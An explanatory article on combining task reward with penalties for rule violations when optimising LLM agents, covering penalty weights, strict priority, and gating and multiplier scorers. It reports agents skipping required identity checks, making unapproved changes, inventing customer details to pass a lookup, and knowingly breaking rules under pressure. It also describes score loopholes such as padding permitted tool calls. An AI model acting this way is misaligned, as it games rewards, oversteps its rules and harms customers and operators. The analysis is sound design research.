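# Task reward and penalties for rule violations in the optimisation of LLM agents

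## The score, the rules and the optimiser

Developers usually want AI agents to finish the tasks people give them without ever breaking a handful of critical rules. A common approach is to combine both goals into one score. Each attempt at a task earns points for success and loses a fixed number of points if the agent broke a critical rule. An automatic procedure then adjusts the agent to raise its average score. This method is simple and suits existing training software, most of which is built to use a single number. The agent's resulting behaviour depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

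### Agents, episodes and the penalised score

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that can act through tools, such as a database search or a payment command. A program around the model runs whatever tool calls the model produces and returns the results as text, and the model then produces its next step. The developer sets out the job and its rules in a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input.

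An episode is one complete attempt by the agent at one task, from instruction to final state. In *EnvRL* (2026), it ends when the agent completes the task or runs out of steps. The AI developer Anthropic calls an episode a trial, and many papers call it a rollout. In the older preference-based training of chatbots, an episode was a single prompt and a single reply (*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). An agent's episode can run to dozens of steps, any of which might break a rule, but the reward typically arrives only at the end, as a signal of success or failure (*TAPO*, 2026).

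An agent's policy is its overall way of behaving, defined formally as the probability it assigns to each possible next action, given everything that has happened in the episode so far. The prompt and the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, determine the policy. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same agent can follow a rule in one episode and break it in the next under near-identical conditions. The useful measure is therefore the violation rate, the share of episodes that contain a critical violation.

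A scorer marks each finished episode twice. The task reward, R, measures task success on a scale from 0 to 1. The violation mark, V, is 1 if the agent broke a critical rule anywhere in the episode and 0 if it did not, so a second violation in the same episode adds nothing. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, record the same pair of marks for every episode, with R simply 0 or 1. The penalised score combines the two:

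S = R − λV

The penalty weight, λ, is the number of points that a critical violation subtracts from the score. With λ = 5, an episode with no violations scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An episode that succeeds by committing a critical violation scores −4.

This is a small case of scalarisation, the widespread practice of turning several goals into one number. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) write the reward for their coding agents as a weighted sum of criteria. Task completion is the main criterion, and the others include writing style and the use of specific tools. Frans and colleagues stress that scalarisation discards information. At λ = 1, for example, an episode scores 0 if the agent succeeds by breaking a rule, and also if it breaks no rule but gets nothing done.

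### Two kinds of optimiser

An optimiser is whatever changes the agent to raise its score. The simplest kind is selection, which runs several candidate agents on the same tasks and keeps the one with the highest average score. Most work on agents, though, uses reinforcement learning or prompt search.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The agent attempts each task several times, the scorer marks every attempt, and the algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts slightly more probable and those in the worse attempts slightly less. The cycle then repeats with the updated model and a new batch of tasks. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), "better" means better than the average of the attempts at the same task. In the ordinary form of this training, the algorithm receives only the score, with no explanation of what went wrong, so it needs many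 episodes. Frans and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model for 200 steps, with 32 groups of 32 attempts at each step, or roughly 200,000 episodes.

Prompt search leaves the weights frozen and rewrites the system prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It picks one, runs the agent on a few tasks, and passes the transcripts, scores and any written feedback to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and drafts a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on those tasks, it joins the pool and is scored on a larger validation set. When the budget of episodes runs out, the search returns the prompt with the best average score on that set. On the paper's six tasks, this method beat GRPO by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer episodes. It also works on commercial models whose weights the developer cannot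 change. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) applies prompt search to agents with explicit limits on tool use and safety violations.

The two methods differ a great deal in mechanics, and *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) even runs them side by side in one training process. Their target is the same. Agrawal and colleagues write it as one formula for both: find the prompts, the weights, or both, that give the highest expected value of a metric over the distribution of tasks. "Expected value" here means the long-run average over episodes. If the metric is plain success or failure, that average is the success rate, as *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) spells out. If the metric is the penalised score, the average splits into two pieces:

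average S = average R − λ × violation rate

So an optimiser that works on the average of S responds only to how well a policy does the tasks and how often it breaks a critical rule. The average doesn't depend on whether the violations occur in easy or hard episodes, or in successful or failed ones.

### A refund agent with three policies

One example is a customer-service agent for an online shop that can look up orders, check a customer's identity against the account, and issue refunds. Its one critical rule is that it must check the customer's identity before issuing any refund.

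Current test environments contain rules of this kind. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, a fictional bank's agent may not share or change anything until the caller has given the last four digits of a card, a name, and either the address or the phone number on file. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) introduces a software library for agents using a code example of a refund agent, which also begins with an identity check. Sah and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent makes a consequential change before a required identity check, even if the task then succeeds.

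For the shop's agent, R is 1 if the customer's request is resolved correctly and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the agent issued a refund without completing the check. Most people who ask for a refund are who they say they are, so an agent that skips the check will usually still send the right amount to the right account. When it does, the episode has R = 1 and V = 1.

Suppose that three policies are open to this agent. The figures are invented, but the trade-off is a realistic one.

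Cautious apologises and ends the conversation in every hard case, such as when a customer cannot find the order number or gives an old address. It resolves 40% of requests and never breaks the rule. Careful takes on the hard cases and does the checks, but it occasionally makes a mistake, such as accepting a name alone when the rule requires two details. It resolves 70% of requests and breaks the rule in 2% of episodes. Shortcut skips the check when it would prevent the agent from resolving a request. It resolves 90% of requests and breaks the rule in 10% of episodes.

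The arithmetic is easiest per hundred episodes. At λ = 5, Careful earns 70 points from its tasks and loses 5 points for each of its two violations, which leaves 60 points, or 0.60 per episode. The same sum for each policy at three penalty weights gives this:

| Policy | Task success | Violation rate | Average score at λ = 1 | At λ = 5 | At λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
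| Careful | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.10 |

Shortcut has the highest score at λ = 1, Careful at λ = 5, and Cautious at λ = 20, where Careful trails it by only 0.10. The policies are the same in every column, so the developer changes the behaviour that the optimiser would move towards by changing λ alone. At λ = 5, an agent that never breaks the rule and an agent that breaks it in one episode out of ten both score 0.40.

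### What task success leaves out

With λ at 0, the score is plain task success, and Shortcut wins with 0.90 against 0.70 and 0.40. These figures are invented, but evidence from current agents gives little support to the idea that an agent good enough to complete its tasks will mostly follow the rules as well.

The basic problem is that following many important rules does not affect the outcome. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls these rules outcome-neutral. In its simulated stand-ins for phone-agent work, training on the outcome alone produced agents that solved the tasks but broke these rules in nearly every episode. Optimising R will not teach an agent to check a customer's identity if R is the same either way, and it will teach the agent to skip the check if skipping it avoids a few failures.

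τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, makes the gap easy to see. An agent with the tools of an airline or a shop serves a simulated customer, and the reward depends mainly on whether the database ends in the expected state. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi had the simulated customers push back the first time the agent asked ("just do it and stop asking") and say yes only if it asked again, so a compliant agent could still finish every task. With GPT-4.1 as its model, the standard agent made unapproved changes in 13 of the 50 tasks; with Claude Haiku 5.5 it did so in 29 out of 128 runs. In the first Haiku run 13 tasks contained such a change, and 8 of those 13 still received full reward. These are small numbers from a single domain, and with cooperative customers the Haiku agent broke the rule in none of the 50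 tasks. But a reward that reads the final database cannot separate a change the customer agreed to from one the customer did not.

Sah and colleagues report a case even closer to the refund example. A customer of the simulated shop declined to share identifying details, so the agent, running on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, made some up. It searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the lookup tool accepted this, and the episode ended with a reward of 1. In most of their settings, the agent succeeded without breaking any rules in fewer than 5% of episodes. The experiments covered only models of 9 and 20 billion parameters, and larger models may well do better.

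Newer models do better, though not well. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a language model to judge the full transcripts of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, and found procedural faults in between 27% and 78% of the successes. Their manual review of the 131 airline cases confirmed about 94% of them. The range overstates how common critical violations are, because it also counts misquoted prices and unanswered questions. Actions that broke the airline's policy made up between 24% and 35% of the faults in the airline cases, depending on the model. Similar caution applies to *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), which presents software that checks transcripts against rules drawn from the agent's own prompt. Its worked example is an airline transcript from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned full reward despite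 several violations, but these were faults such as chatty phrasing and a skipped re-check after a cancellation.

Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks (0.68 against 0.61), but a lower one when only successes without procedural faults counted (0.16 against 0.27). A developer who chose between the two by task reward would have chosen the model with fewer fault-free successes.

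Other rules do affect the outcome because they block the agent's goal, and in these cases task reward is harmful. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could fully meet the goal only by breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a payment that still lacked an approval. A reward for goal completion would give full marks only to runs that broke the rule. Lee and colleagues did no training, but they varied the pressure to finish. In one condition, they gave the agent only the task. In the other, they also instructed it to finish the work, and the software sent it back up to six times if it stopped early. Across 12 open models, the share of runs that violated rules in internal documents rose from 32.2% to 43.6% with the added pressure. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b under pressure,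 so some models can stop short when they should.

Ignorance of the rule explains almost none of these violations. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the agent had seen the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted.

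## Why a fixed penalty sets a price and not a prohibition

The shop's rule is never to issue a refund before checking the customer's identity. Yet with λ = 1, the best-scoring policy broke the rule in a tenth of its episodes, because the score only subtracts a fixed number of points for breaking it. "Never" can mean several things as an instruction to an optimiser, and a fixed penalty captures only the weakest of them.

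### What "never" can mean

A hard constraint is a requirement whose violation no amount of task reward can offset. A policy meets it only if its violation rate is exactly zero, and the developer chooses the policy with the highest task success among those that meet it. In the refund example, only Cautious qualifies, so the developer would choose it, with 40% of requests resolved. Without Cautious, no policy would qualify, and the developer would have nothing to deploy.

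A strict priority ordering can always rank the available policies. It ranks them by violation rate and compares task success only when two rates are equal. This is called a lexicographic ordering, because a dictionary likewise compares second letters only when the first letters match. Cautious ranks first here too. If Cautious is removed, Careful ranks above Shortcut because its violation rate is 2% rather than 10%, whatever their success rates.

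A developer can also set a limit on the average violation rate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes the general problem of maximising the expected value of one reward while keeping the expected values of others above set thresholds. With a limit of 2%, the best policy is Careful, and with a limit of 10%, it is Shortcut. Violations within the limit carry no penalty, so a policy at 2% gains nothing by reducing its rate to 1%. A limit of zero is the same as the hard constraint.

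The last possibility is a strong preference, where violations count heavily against a policy but enough extra success outweighs them. The penalised score always represents this kind of preference, however large the penalty weight.

### The exchange rate

One more violation per hundred episodes lowers the average score by λ/100, but the policy still scores higher if its average success rises by more than that. At λ = 5, five extra successes per hundred episodes cancel one extra violation, and six raise the score. The first violation per hundred episodes lowers the score by as much as the fifty-first.

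A larger λ increases the penalty for each violation, but breaking the rule can still pay off in total reward if it raises the success rate enough. At λ = 100, one violation per hundred episodes lowers the average reward by 1, which is the most that success can add. But one violation per ten thousand episodes lowers it by only 0.01, so a policy that gains two percentage points of success this way has a higher average reward. In general, violations that raise the success rate by g increase the average reward if they raise the violation rate by less than g/λ. This threshold shrinks as λ grows but stays above zero for any finite λ.

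With an infinite penalty, any policy that ever breaks the rule would have an average reward of minus infinity, so an agent that breaks it once in a million episodes would score the same as one that breaks it every time. Such a penalty is therefore little use for improving an agent that currently breaks the rule sometimes.

### Ranking episodes is not ranking policies

A developer can choose λ so that every episode without a violation scores higher than every episode with one, but this does not guarantee that the rule takes strict priority over the task. With λ = 2, for example, an episode with a violation scores at most −1, and an episode without one scores at least 0, even if the agent got nothing done in it.

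At λ = 2, the average score is 0.40 for Cautious, 0.66 for Careful and 0.70 for Shortcut. Shortcut has the highest average even though it has the most violations and each of its violating episodes ranks below every clean episode of any policy.

This is because the optimiser chooses between whole policies, each of which produces many episodes. Per hundred episodes, Shortcut has 20 more successes than Careful and 8 more violations, which adds 20 points and subtracts 16, a net gain of 4 points over Careful. Most of Shortcut's episodes are successes without violations, and their rewards outweigh the penalties.

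Any λ above 1 scores every clean episode above every episode with a violation. Ranking the policies by how rarely they break the rule takes a larger λ. Careful scores higher than Shortcut only when λ is above 2.5, and Cautious scores higher than Careful only when λ is above 15. Each threshold is the difference in success rate divided by the difference in violation rate. At λ = 2, a developer who checks the scoring rule on pairs of transcripts will therefore find nothing wrong with it, even though Shortcut still scores higher than Careful.

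### The continuity axiom

A better formula for scoring episodes would not solve this, because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s in their work on game theory. The theorem sets out when ranking risky options is equivalent to ranking them by the average of some number assigned to each outcome. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies it to reinforcement learning. The outcomes in that paper are histories of what an agent observed and did, which here means episodes, and a policy amounts to a probability distribution over them.

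The theorem has four axioms. Completeness requires a verdict on any two distributions, even if the verdict is a tie. Transitivity rules out cycles. Under independence, if A ranks above B, it still does after both have been mixed in the same proportion with some third option C. Continuity concerns three options ranked A, B, C from best to worst. It requires a break-even point, some probability p at which a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a way to give each episode a number so that the ranking follows the average. (Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom for rewards that arrive step by step. A single score for the whole episode doesn't need it.)

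The case against reproducing strict priority with a score then takes four steps:

1. An optimiser that maximises an average score ranks policies by the average of a number attached to each episode.
2. Every such ranking satisfies continuity. As p rises from 0 to 1, the average score of the gamble slides from C's score up to A's, so somewhere on the way it equals B's.
3. Strict priority violates continuity. Let A be a clean success, B a clean failure and C an episode with a violation. At p = 1 the gamble is simply A, which ranks above B. At any smaller p, even 0.999999, there is some chance of a violation and the gamble ranks below B. No value of p gives a tie.
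4. So no score for single episodes, whatever its formula, reproduces strict priority once an optimiser averages it.

Under the penalised score, an agent that succeeds in every episode and breaks the rule in a share v of them averages 1 − λv. An agent that does nothing averages 0, so the two tie when v = 1/λ. At λ = 5, an agent that always succeeds but breaks the rule in one episode out of five scores the same as one that never starts work. At λ = 1,000, the two tie when the violation rate is one in a thousand.

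Strict priority violates only the continuity axiom and satisfies the other three, so it ranks policies coherently, but a single number can't represent that ranking. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner extended the theory in 1953 by dropping continuity, which led to utilities with several dimensions.

A limit on the violation rate departs further from the axioms, because it can also break independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small artificial environment, and the refund agent gives the same result. Under a limit of 5%, Careful ranks above Shortcut because only Careful is within the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with Cautious, for instance by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to run, reverses the order. The Shortcut mixture resolves 65% of requests with violations in 5% of episodes, and the Careful mixture resolves 55% with violations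 in 1%. Both are within the limit, so the Shortcut mixture ranks higher because it resolves more requests.

The theorem concerns only rankings over all possible distributions. On a short, fixed list of candidates, a large enough penalty can pick the same winner as strict priority, as λ = 20 does for the three refund policies. But reinforcement learning and prompt search keep producing new policies, and one of them may occasionally violate a rule in return for a gain that none of the original candidates achieved.

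### Whether strict priority is reasonable

Continuity is an assumption about how a sensible ranking behaves, and many people would defend it. Suppose one agent resolves 90% of requests and breaks the identity rule once in a million episodes, while another resolves nothing and never breaks the rule. Strict priority ranks the second agent higher. It would still do so if the first agent broke the rule twice in a million episodes and the second once, so the shop would give up all its successful refunds for a difference no customer would notice. People don't apply strict priority even to grave risks; they drive to work, for example, despite some risk of killing someone.

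Measurement error strengthens the objection, because a developer sees only a count of violations from a test run, not the true rate. Under strict priority, a candidate with one violation in 500 test episodes loses to a candidate with none, whatever their success rates, even though the difference could easily be due to luck.

A defender of strict priority could accept this result. If a rule is meant to hold without exception, then giving up task success for safety is what the developer asked for. A developer who is unwilling to make that trade has learned that the rule was only a strong preference. This position is consistent, but few rules in a shop or a bank would count as exceptionless by this standard.

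The better reply is that the objection depends on risks that nobody can remove. A driver can't bring the chance of a fatal crash to zero without staying at home. But many of an agent's critical rules are about its own actions, and software can guarantee that the agent follows them, for example by blocking a refund until the check is on record. If an agent can achieve a useful amount of success without any violations, strict priority has no absurd consequences and only excludes agents that skip the check. This reply works for the refund rule but not for a rule such as "never give a customer false information", where some error rate will remain whatever the developer does.

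For rules of that second kind, some exchange rate is probably unavoidable. But that doesn't justify any particular λ, because a designer can easily set an exchange rate that nobody would accept if they saw it worked out.

### The crash rates that driving rewards allow

Rewards in self-driving car research typically add points for progress and subtract points for collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers behind them. Knox and colleagues had enough information to calculate the total reward of a whole trip for nine of the ten.

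They started by ranking single trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total, though anyone would choose the parked car, because the points for half a trip outweighed the penalty for the collision.

The other two reward functions ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues added a third trip, in which the car arrives safely. They used the continuity axiom to calculate the mix of safe arrivals and crashes that would score the same as staying parked, then converted it into kilometres driven per collision. For example, if a reward function breaks even at nine safe trips for every crash and the trip is 10 km long, the car drives nine full trips and the half trip that ends in the crash, or 95 km per collision. A policy that drives further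 than that between crashes scores better than a parked car.

The benchmarks for comparison were estimates of how far human drivers travel between collisions that the police record. The shortest distance was for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, calculated by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the crash rate for that age group. None of the nine reward functions required driving as safe as that. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable.

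The human figures are rough estimates, but an error of 2,000 times is too large for that to matter much. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where road safety is the wrong standard. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so they are weak evidence of how companies build self-driving cars today.

Probably none of the researchers involved wanted such a car. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy drove satisfactorily. Keeping the collision penalty low helps during this process, because a policy that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Weights chosen this way reflect what helped a particular algorithm to learn, not an estimate of how many crashes a safe arrival is worth. A better optimiser working on the same reward would still accept crashes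 in exchange for safe arrivals at the rate those weights set.

The designer of an LLM agent can quickly check a value of λ by working out what violation rate it would make acceptable. With λ = 5, an otherwise perfect agent that skips the identity check in just under one episode out of five still scores higher than having no agent at all. If the designer would prefer no agent to this one, λ = 5 is too low.

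### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions*, a 1984 article by the Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter, gives legal terms for this difference. As the magazine *Regulation* (1985) summarised the argument, a price is money that people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A price usually rises gradually as a person does more of the activity, whereas a sanction usually jumps to its full amount as soon as the person crosses the legal limit.

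Cooter's main point is that people respond differently to sanctions and prices. A typical sanction is more than large enough to deter most people, so few of them are near the point of indifference, and a moderate change in its size has little effect. Their behaviour depends instead on where the law draws the line. With a price, many people are weighing costs against benefits, so a moderate change in the amount changes what they do.

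Judged by its effect on behaviour, the fixed penalty is a price, because each change of λ in the refund example, from 1 to 5 to 20, changed the winning behaviour. It has the form of a sanction, since skipping the identity check incurs the full λ at once, regardless of the size of the refund. But it becomes a sanction in Cooter's sense only when λ is so far above every break-even point that doubling or halving it would not change the winning behaviour.

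Cooter also proposed a rule for choosing between prices and sanctions. Officials should set a price when they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best overall. They should use a sanction when they know the right level of behaviour but can't measure the harm. Critical rules for agents mostly fit the second case. The shop knows it wants no unchecked refunds, but it would struggle to say how many resolved requests would make up for one, and it needs that number to set a fixed λ.

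### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that people can treat a penalty as a price. It reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. In week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. The other four were the control group. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

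Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. They stayed high after it ended, at nearly 19. The control group showed no comparable change.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they can't tell from their data which is right. In the explanation based on information, parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they inferred from the fine that nothing worse was coming. In the explanation based on social norms, parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy for about what a babysitter earned in half an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

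The effect may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) used an online survey to ask people about the day-care situation and a similar one involving reporting income for tax. In both, fines reduced the bad behaviour, and people went back to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. The researchers also found very little sign that fines displaced social motives. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the observed behaviour of parents, but the day-care study covered only ten centres in one city.

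For an optimiser, half of the analogy holds. If the penalty is small compared with the benefit, the optimiser will move towards policies that incur it. The surprising half of the result, in which a penalty increases the behaviour, has no counterpart in exact maximisation. Suppose policy 1 has the best average score at one penalty weight and policy 2 has the best at a higher weight. Each beats the other at its own weight:

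R₁ − λ₁v₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁v₂ and R₂ − λ₂v₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂v₁

Here R is a policy's average task reward and v is its violation rate. Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, v₂ can't exceed v₁, so raising the penalty never raises the violation rate of the best-scoring policy. The parents' violations could rise because the penalty could ease their guilt and change their guess about worse consequences, but S includes neither factor.

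This comparison is between penalty weights, not between the agent before and after optimisation. A developer who optimises a careful agent at λ = 1 may well end up with more violations than at the start, as the day-care centres did, but the cause would be the task reward, which the penalty was too small to offset.

The argument also depends on the penalty acting only through the score. In prompt search, the model that rewrites the system prompt may see the scores and could put the penalty into the agent's instructions, for example as a warning that an unchecked refund loses five points. Because language models learn from much human writing about fines and fees, the agent might treat this warning as permission to break the rule and accept the deduction. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to state critical rules in the prompt as plain prohibitions, without the point values.

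## Subtracting points, cancelling the reward, or scaling it down

Several scorers from 2026 cancel or shrink the reward of an episode that contains a violation, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. All of these formulas, including fixed deductions, still give each episode a number for an optimiser to average, so by the continuity argument none of them can reproduce strict priority. They differ in how much reward the agent loses by breaking a rule and in what that loss depends on. Under some of them, the agent loses nothing by breaking a rule when it has no honest way to finish the task.

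### Four formulas

A fixed deduction per episode is the penalised score from the earlier examples, S = R − λV.

A deduction per violation replaces V with N, the number of violations in the episode, so S = R − λN.

A gate cancels the task reward: S = R(1 − V). A clean episode scores R, and any other episode scores 0.

A multiplier scales the reward down: S = R × m. The factor m is 1 for an episode without violations and falls as violations become more frequent or serious. A gate is the extreme case, in which m drops straight to 0.

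The table applies each formula to five possible episodes of the refund agent. Some customers want refunds on several orders in one conversation, so an episode can contain several unchecked refunds. The penalty weight is 5, and the multiplier in the last column halves the reward for each violation.

| Episode | Fixed deduction | Deduction per violation | Gate | Halving multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
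| Success, no violation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, one violation | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Success, three violations | −4 | −14 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Failure, no violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, one violation | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of deduction can push a score below zero, but the gate and the multiplier can only take away reward that the episode would have earned. If the agent fails the task anyway, an unchecked refund doesn't lower its score under either one.

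### After the first violation

The fixed deduction has a different gap. As its second and third rows show, violations after the first add no further penalty. Suppose a customer wants refunds on three orders and the agent has sent the first one without checking the customer's identity. The episode has lost 5 points whatever the agent does next. Checking the customer's identity now could only lower the score, because the customer might fail the check and the task would then fail too.

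Raising λ doesn't help. Careful breaks the rule in 2% of its episodes. Suppose that in those episodes it drops all further checks after the first slip, and that this raises its success rate in them from 70% to 90%. Average task reward rises by 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. The violation rate stays at 2%, since those episodes already contained a violation, so the average score also rises by 0.004, whether λ is 5 or 5,000. The gain is tiny because slips are rare. For an agent that slips in half its episodes, as one might early in training, the same change would raise the average score by 0.10.

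Criminal law has the same difficulty, as in the proverb "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb". Economists call the incentive to stop at the smaller crime marginal deterrence. A gate also lacks marginal deterrence, but the effect is milder because further violations gain nothing. Once the reward is cancelled, it stays the same whatever the agent does in the rest of the episode.

A deduction per violation restores the incentive to avoid further violations, since each unchecked refund subtracts another 5 points. It also means that ten violations in one episode lower the average reward as much as one violation in each of ten episodes. This may suit a shop that cares about the number of unchecked refunds, but it may not suit a developer who wants as few bad episodes as possible.

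The scorer also needs a definition of one violation. If it counts payment commands, an agent that bundles three unchecked refunds into one command loses 5 points instead of 15. Longer episodes offer more chances to break the rule, so an agent can also lose fewer points by handling one refund and sending the customer elsewhere for the other two. A developer could soften both effects by combining the two deductions, with a large one for the first violation and a smaller one for each later violation. In training, a developer can also apply a deduction to the action that broke the rule rather than to the episode's total.

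### Cancelling the reward

For the refund agent, a gate is about as lenient as a penalty with a weight of 1, although it sounds like the strictest option because any violation cancels the episode's entire reward.

If violations are equally common in successful and failed episodes, 90% of Shortcut's successful episodes are clean. It resolves 90% of requests, so its average score is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Careful gets 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.69, and Cautious gets 0.40. With the same task success, Shortcut would still beat Careful if it broke the rule in 23% of its episodes, and it would still beat Cautious at 55%.

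This is because a gate deducts whatever task reward the episode would otherwise have earned, which is at most 1. If all of Shortcut's violations occur in successful episodes, which is consistent with it skipping the check to get requests resolved, its score under the gate is 0.80, the same as at λ = 1.

A gate that catches every violation guarantees that no violation raises the score of its own episode, because a clean episode can't score less than 0. Shortcut's 0.81 comes entirely from its clean successes, 81 per hundred episodes, compared with 69 for Careful. But turning Shortcut's ten violations into polite refusals would not change its score, so optimisation does not push the agent towards that change, even though it is the one the shop most wants.

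Gates still have advantages. They need no penalty weight, so the developer only has to decide what counts as a violation. When R is 0 or 1, the average gated reward is simply the share of episodes in which the agent did the job and followed every rule. Ranking by this kind of figure reversed the order of Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks. Each episode's gated reward also stays between 0 and 1, so one disastrous episode can't dominate the average. A gate works the same if the reward scale changes, whereas a deduction of 5 becomes trivial if the developer starts marking tasks out of 100.

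These are strong reasons to use a gate when reporting results, where readers want one number that is hard to misread. The case for using it in optimisation is weaker, because a gate gives a refund issued without checks the same score as an apology.

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cancels part or all of the reward, depending on the violation. Its benchmark, ERP-Bench, contains 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, an open-source program that companies use to manage orders, stock and invoices. In a typical task, the agent must cover a list of customer orders by their deadlines at the lowest cost, while respecting rules about suppliers and budgets. The reward is out of 100 points: 25 for meeting the constraints, 60 for the quality of the plan compared with the best possible one, and 15 for linking the new records to the orders they serve. If the agent violates any explicit constraint,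 it loses the 60 and the 15 and keeps only partial credit from the 25. A few structural violations set the whole reward to zero.

A plan that is cheap because it breaks a supplier rule therefore earns nothing for its low cost. Across 15,000 test trials with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of trials and found the best plan in 17.4%. When they met every constraint, their plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for quality. The agents failed mostly by breaking constraints, not by planning badly within them, so a scorer that counted plan quality even when constraints were broken could have given many of those plans high marks.

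ERP-Bench avoids the main weakness of gates by design. A solver, a program that searches for the best plan, certified that each task has a solution within all the constraints, and the pipeline discarded 732 candidate tasks. Unless a task's specification is wrong, an agent never has to break a rule to complete it.

The partial credit would be a mistake for a critical rule, however, because a plan that breaks one constraint and meets the rest can outscore an agent that does nothing, which scores 0 on all 300 tasks. That is sensible for a missed delivery date but not for an unchecked refund. Like the scorer in τ-bench, this one checks only the final state of the database, so it misses violations that don't affect that state.

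### Scaling the reward down

Unlike a gate, a multiplier can treat a small breach differently from a serious one, but it usually leaves an agent that breaks a rule with some of the reward.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents software that tests whether agents answer questions about a company's records using only evidence they were allowed to see. It scores the answer and the search behind it, combines the two scores, and multiplies the result by (1 − v)², where v is a violation rate over all the tool calls in a run. Violations include looking up documents closed to a given employee or written after a given date. The multiplier is 0.56 at a violation rate of 25%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.06 at 75%. Flynt squared the term so that accurate answers could not make up for a high violation rate.

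Squaring penalises early violations more than later ones. Going from 0% to 25% violations lowers the score by 0.44, while going from 50% to 75% lowers it by only 0.19. This is a weaker form of the problem with cancelling the reward, where a second violation adds no penalty.

The larger problem is that v is a rate, so extra permitted calls lower it. One forbidden lookup in two calls gives a multiplier of 0.25, while one in twenty gives 0.90. An agent could more than triple its score by adding eighteen pointless but permitted lookups, although the forbidden one would be just as serious. A count of violations would stay the same however many permitted calls the agent added.

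Flynt's results also show how averaging can weaken the effect of a multiplier. The test agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a violation rate of 12.4% on questions about what an employee could have known, which cut its average score on those questions from 0.468 to 0.359. In one of those runs, it opened meeting transcripts that the employee's role could not access, and the software counted seven violations. Yet the run's published adjusted score, 0.230, matches the formula with a multiplier of 1, which leaves a score unchanged. The violations had already lowered the mark for the search, but the multiplier seems to have been applied only to the group average. The software also reports the unadjusted score and the violation rates separately, so a developer need not rely on the combined number.

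The most lenient of these formulas comes from a company that trained and deployed an agent with it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent for a referral programme that pays existing customers bonuses for inviting friends. The reward starts with a mark between 0 and 1, based mainly on how well the agent's evidence supports its answer and how much of the necessary information the answer covers. The scorer then multiplies that mark by 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v).

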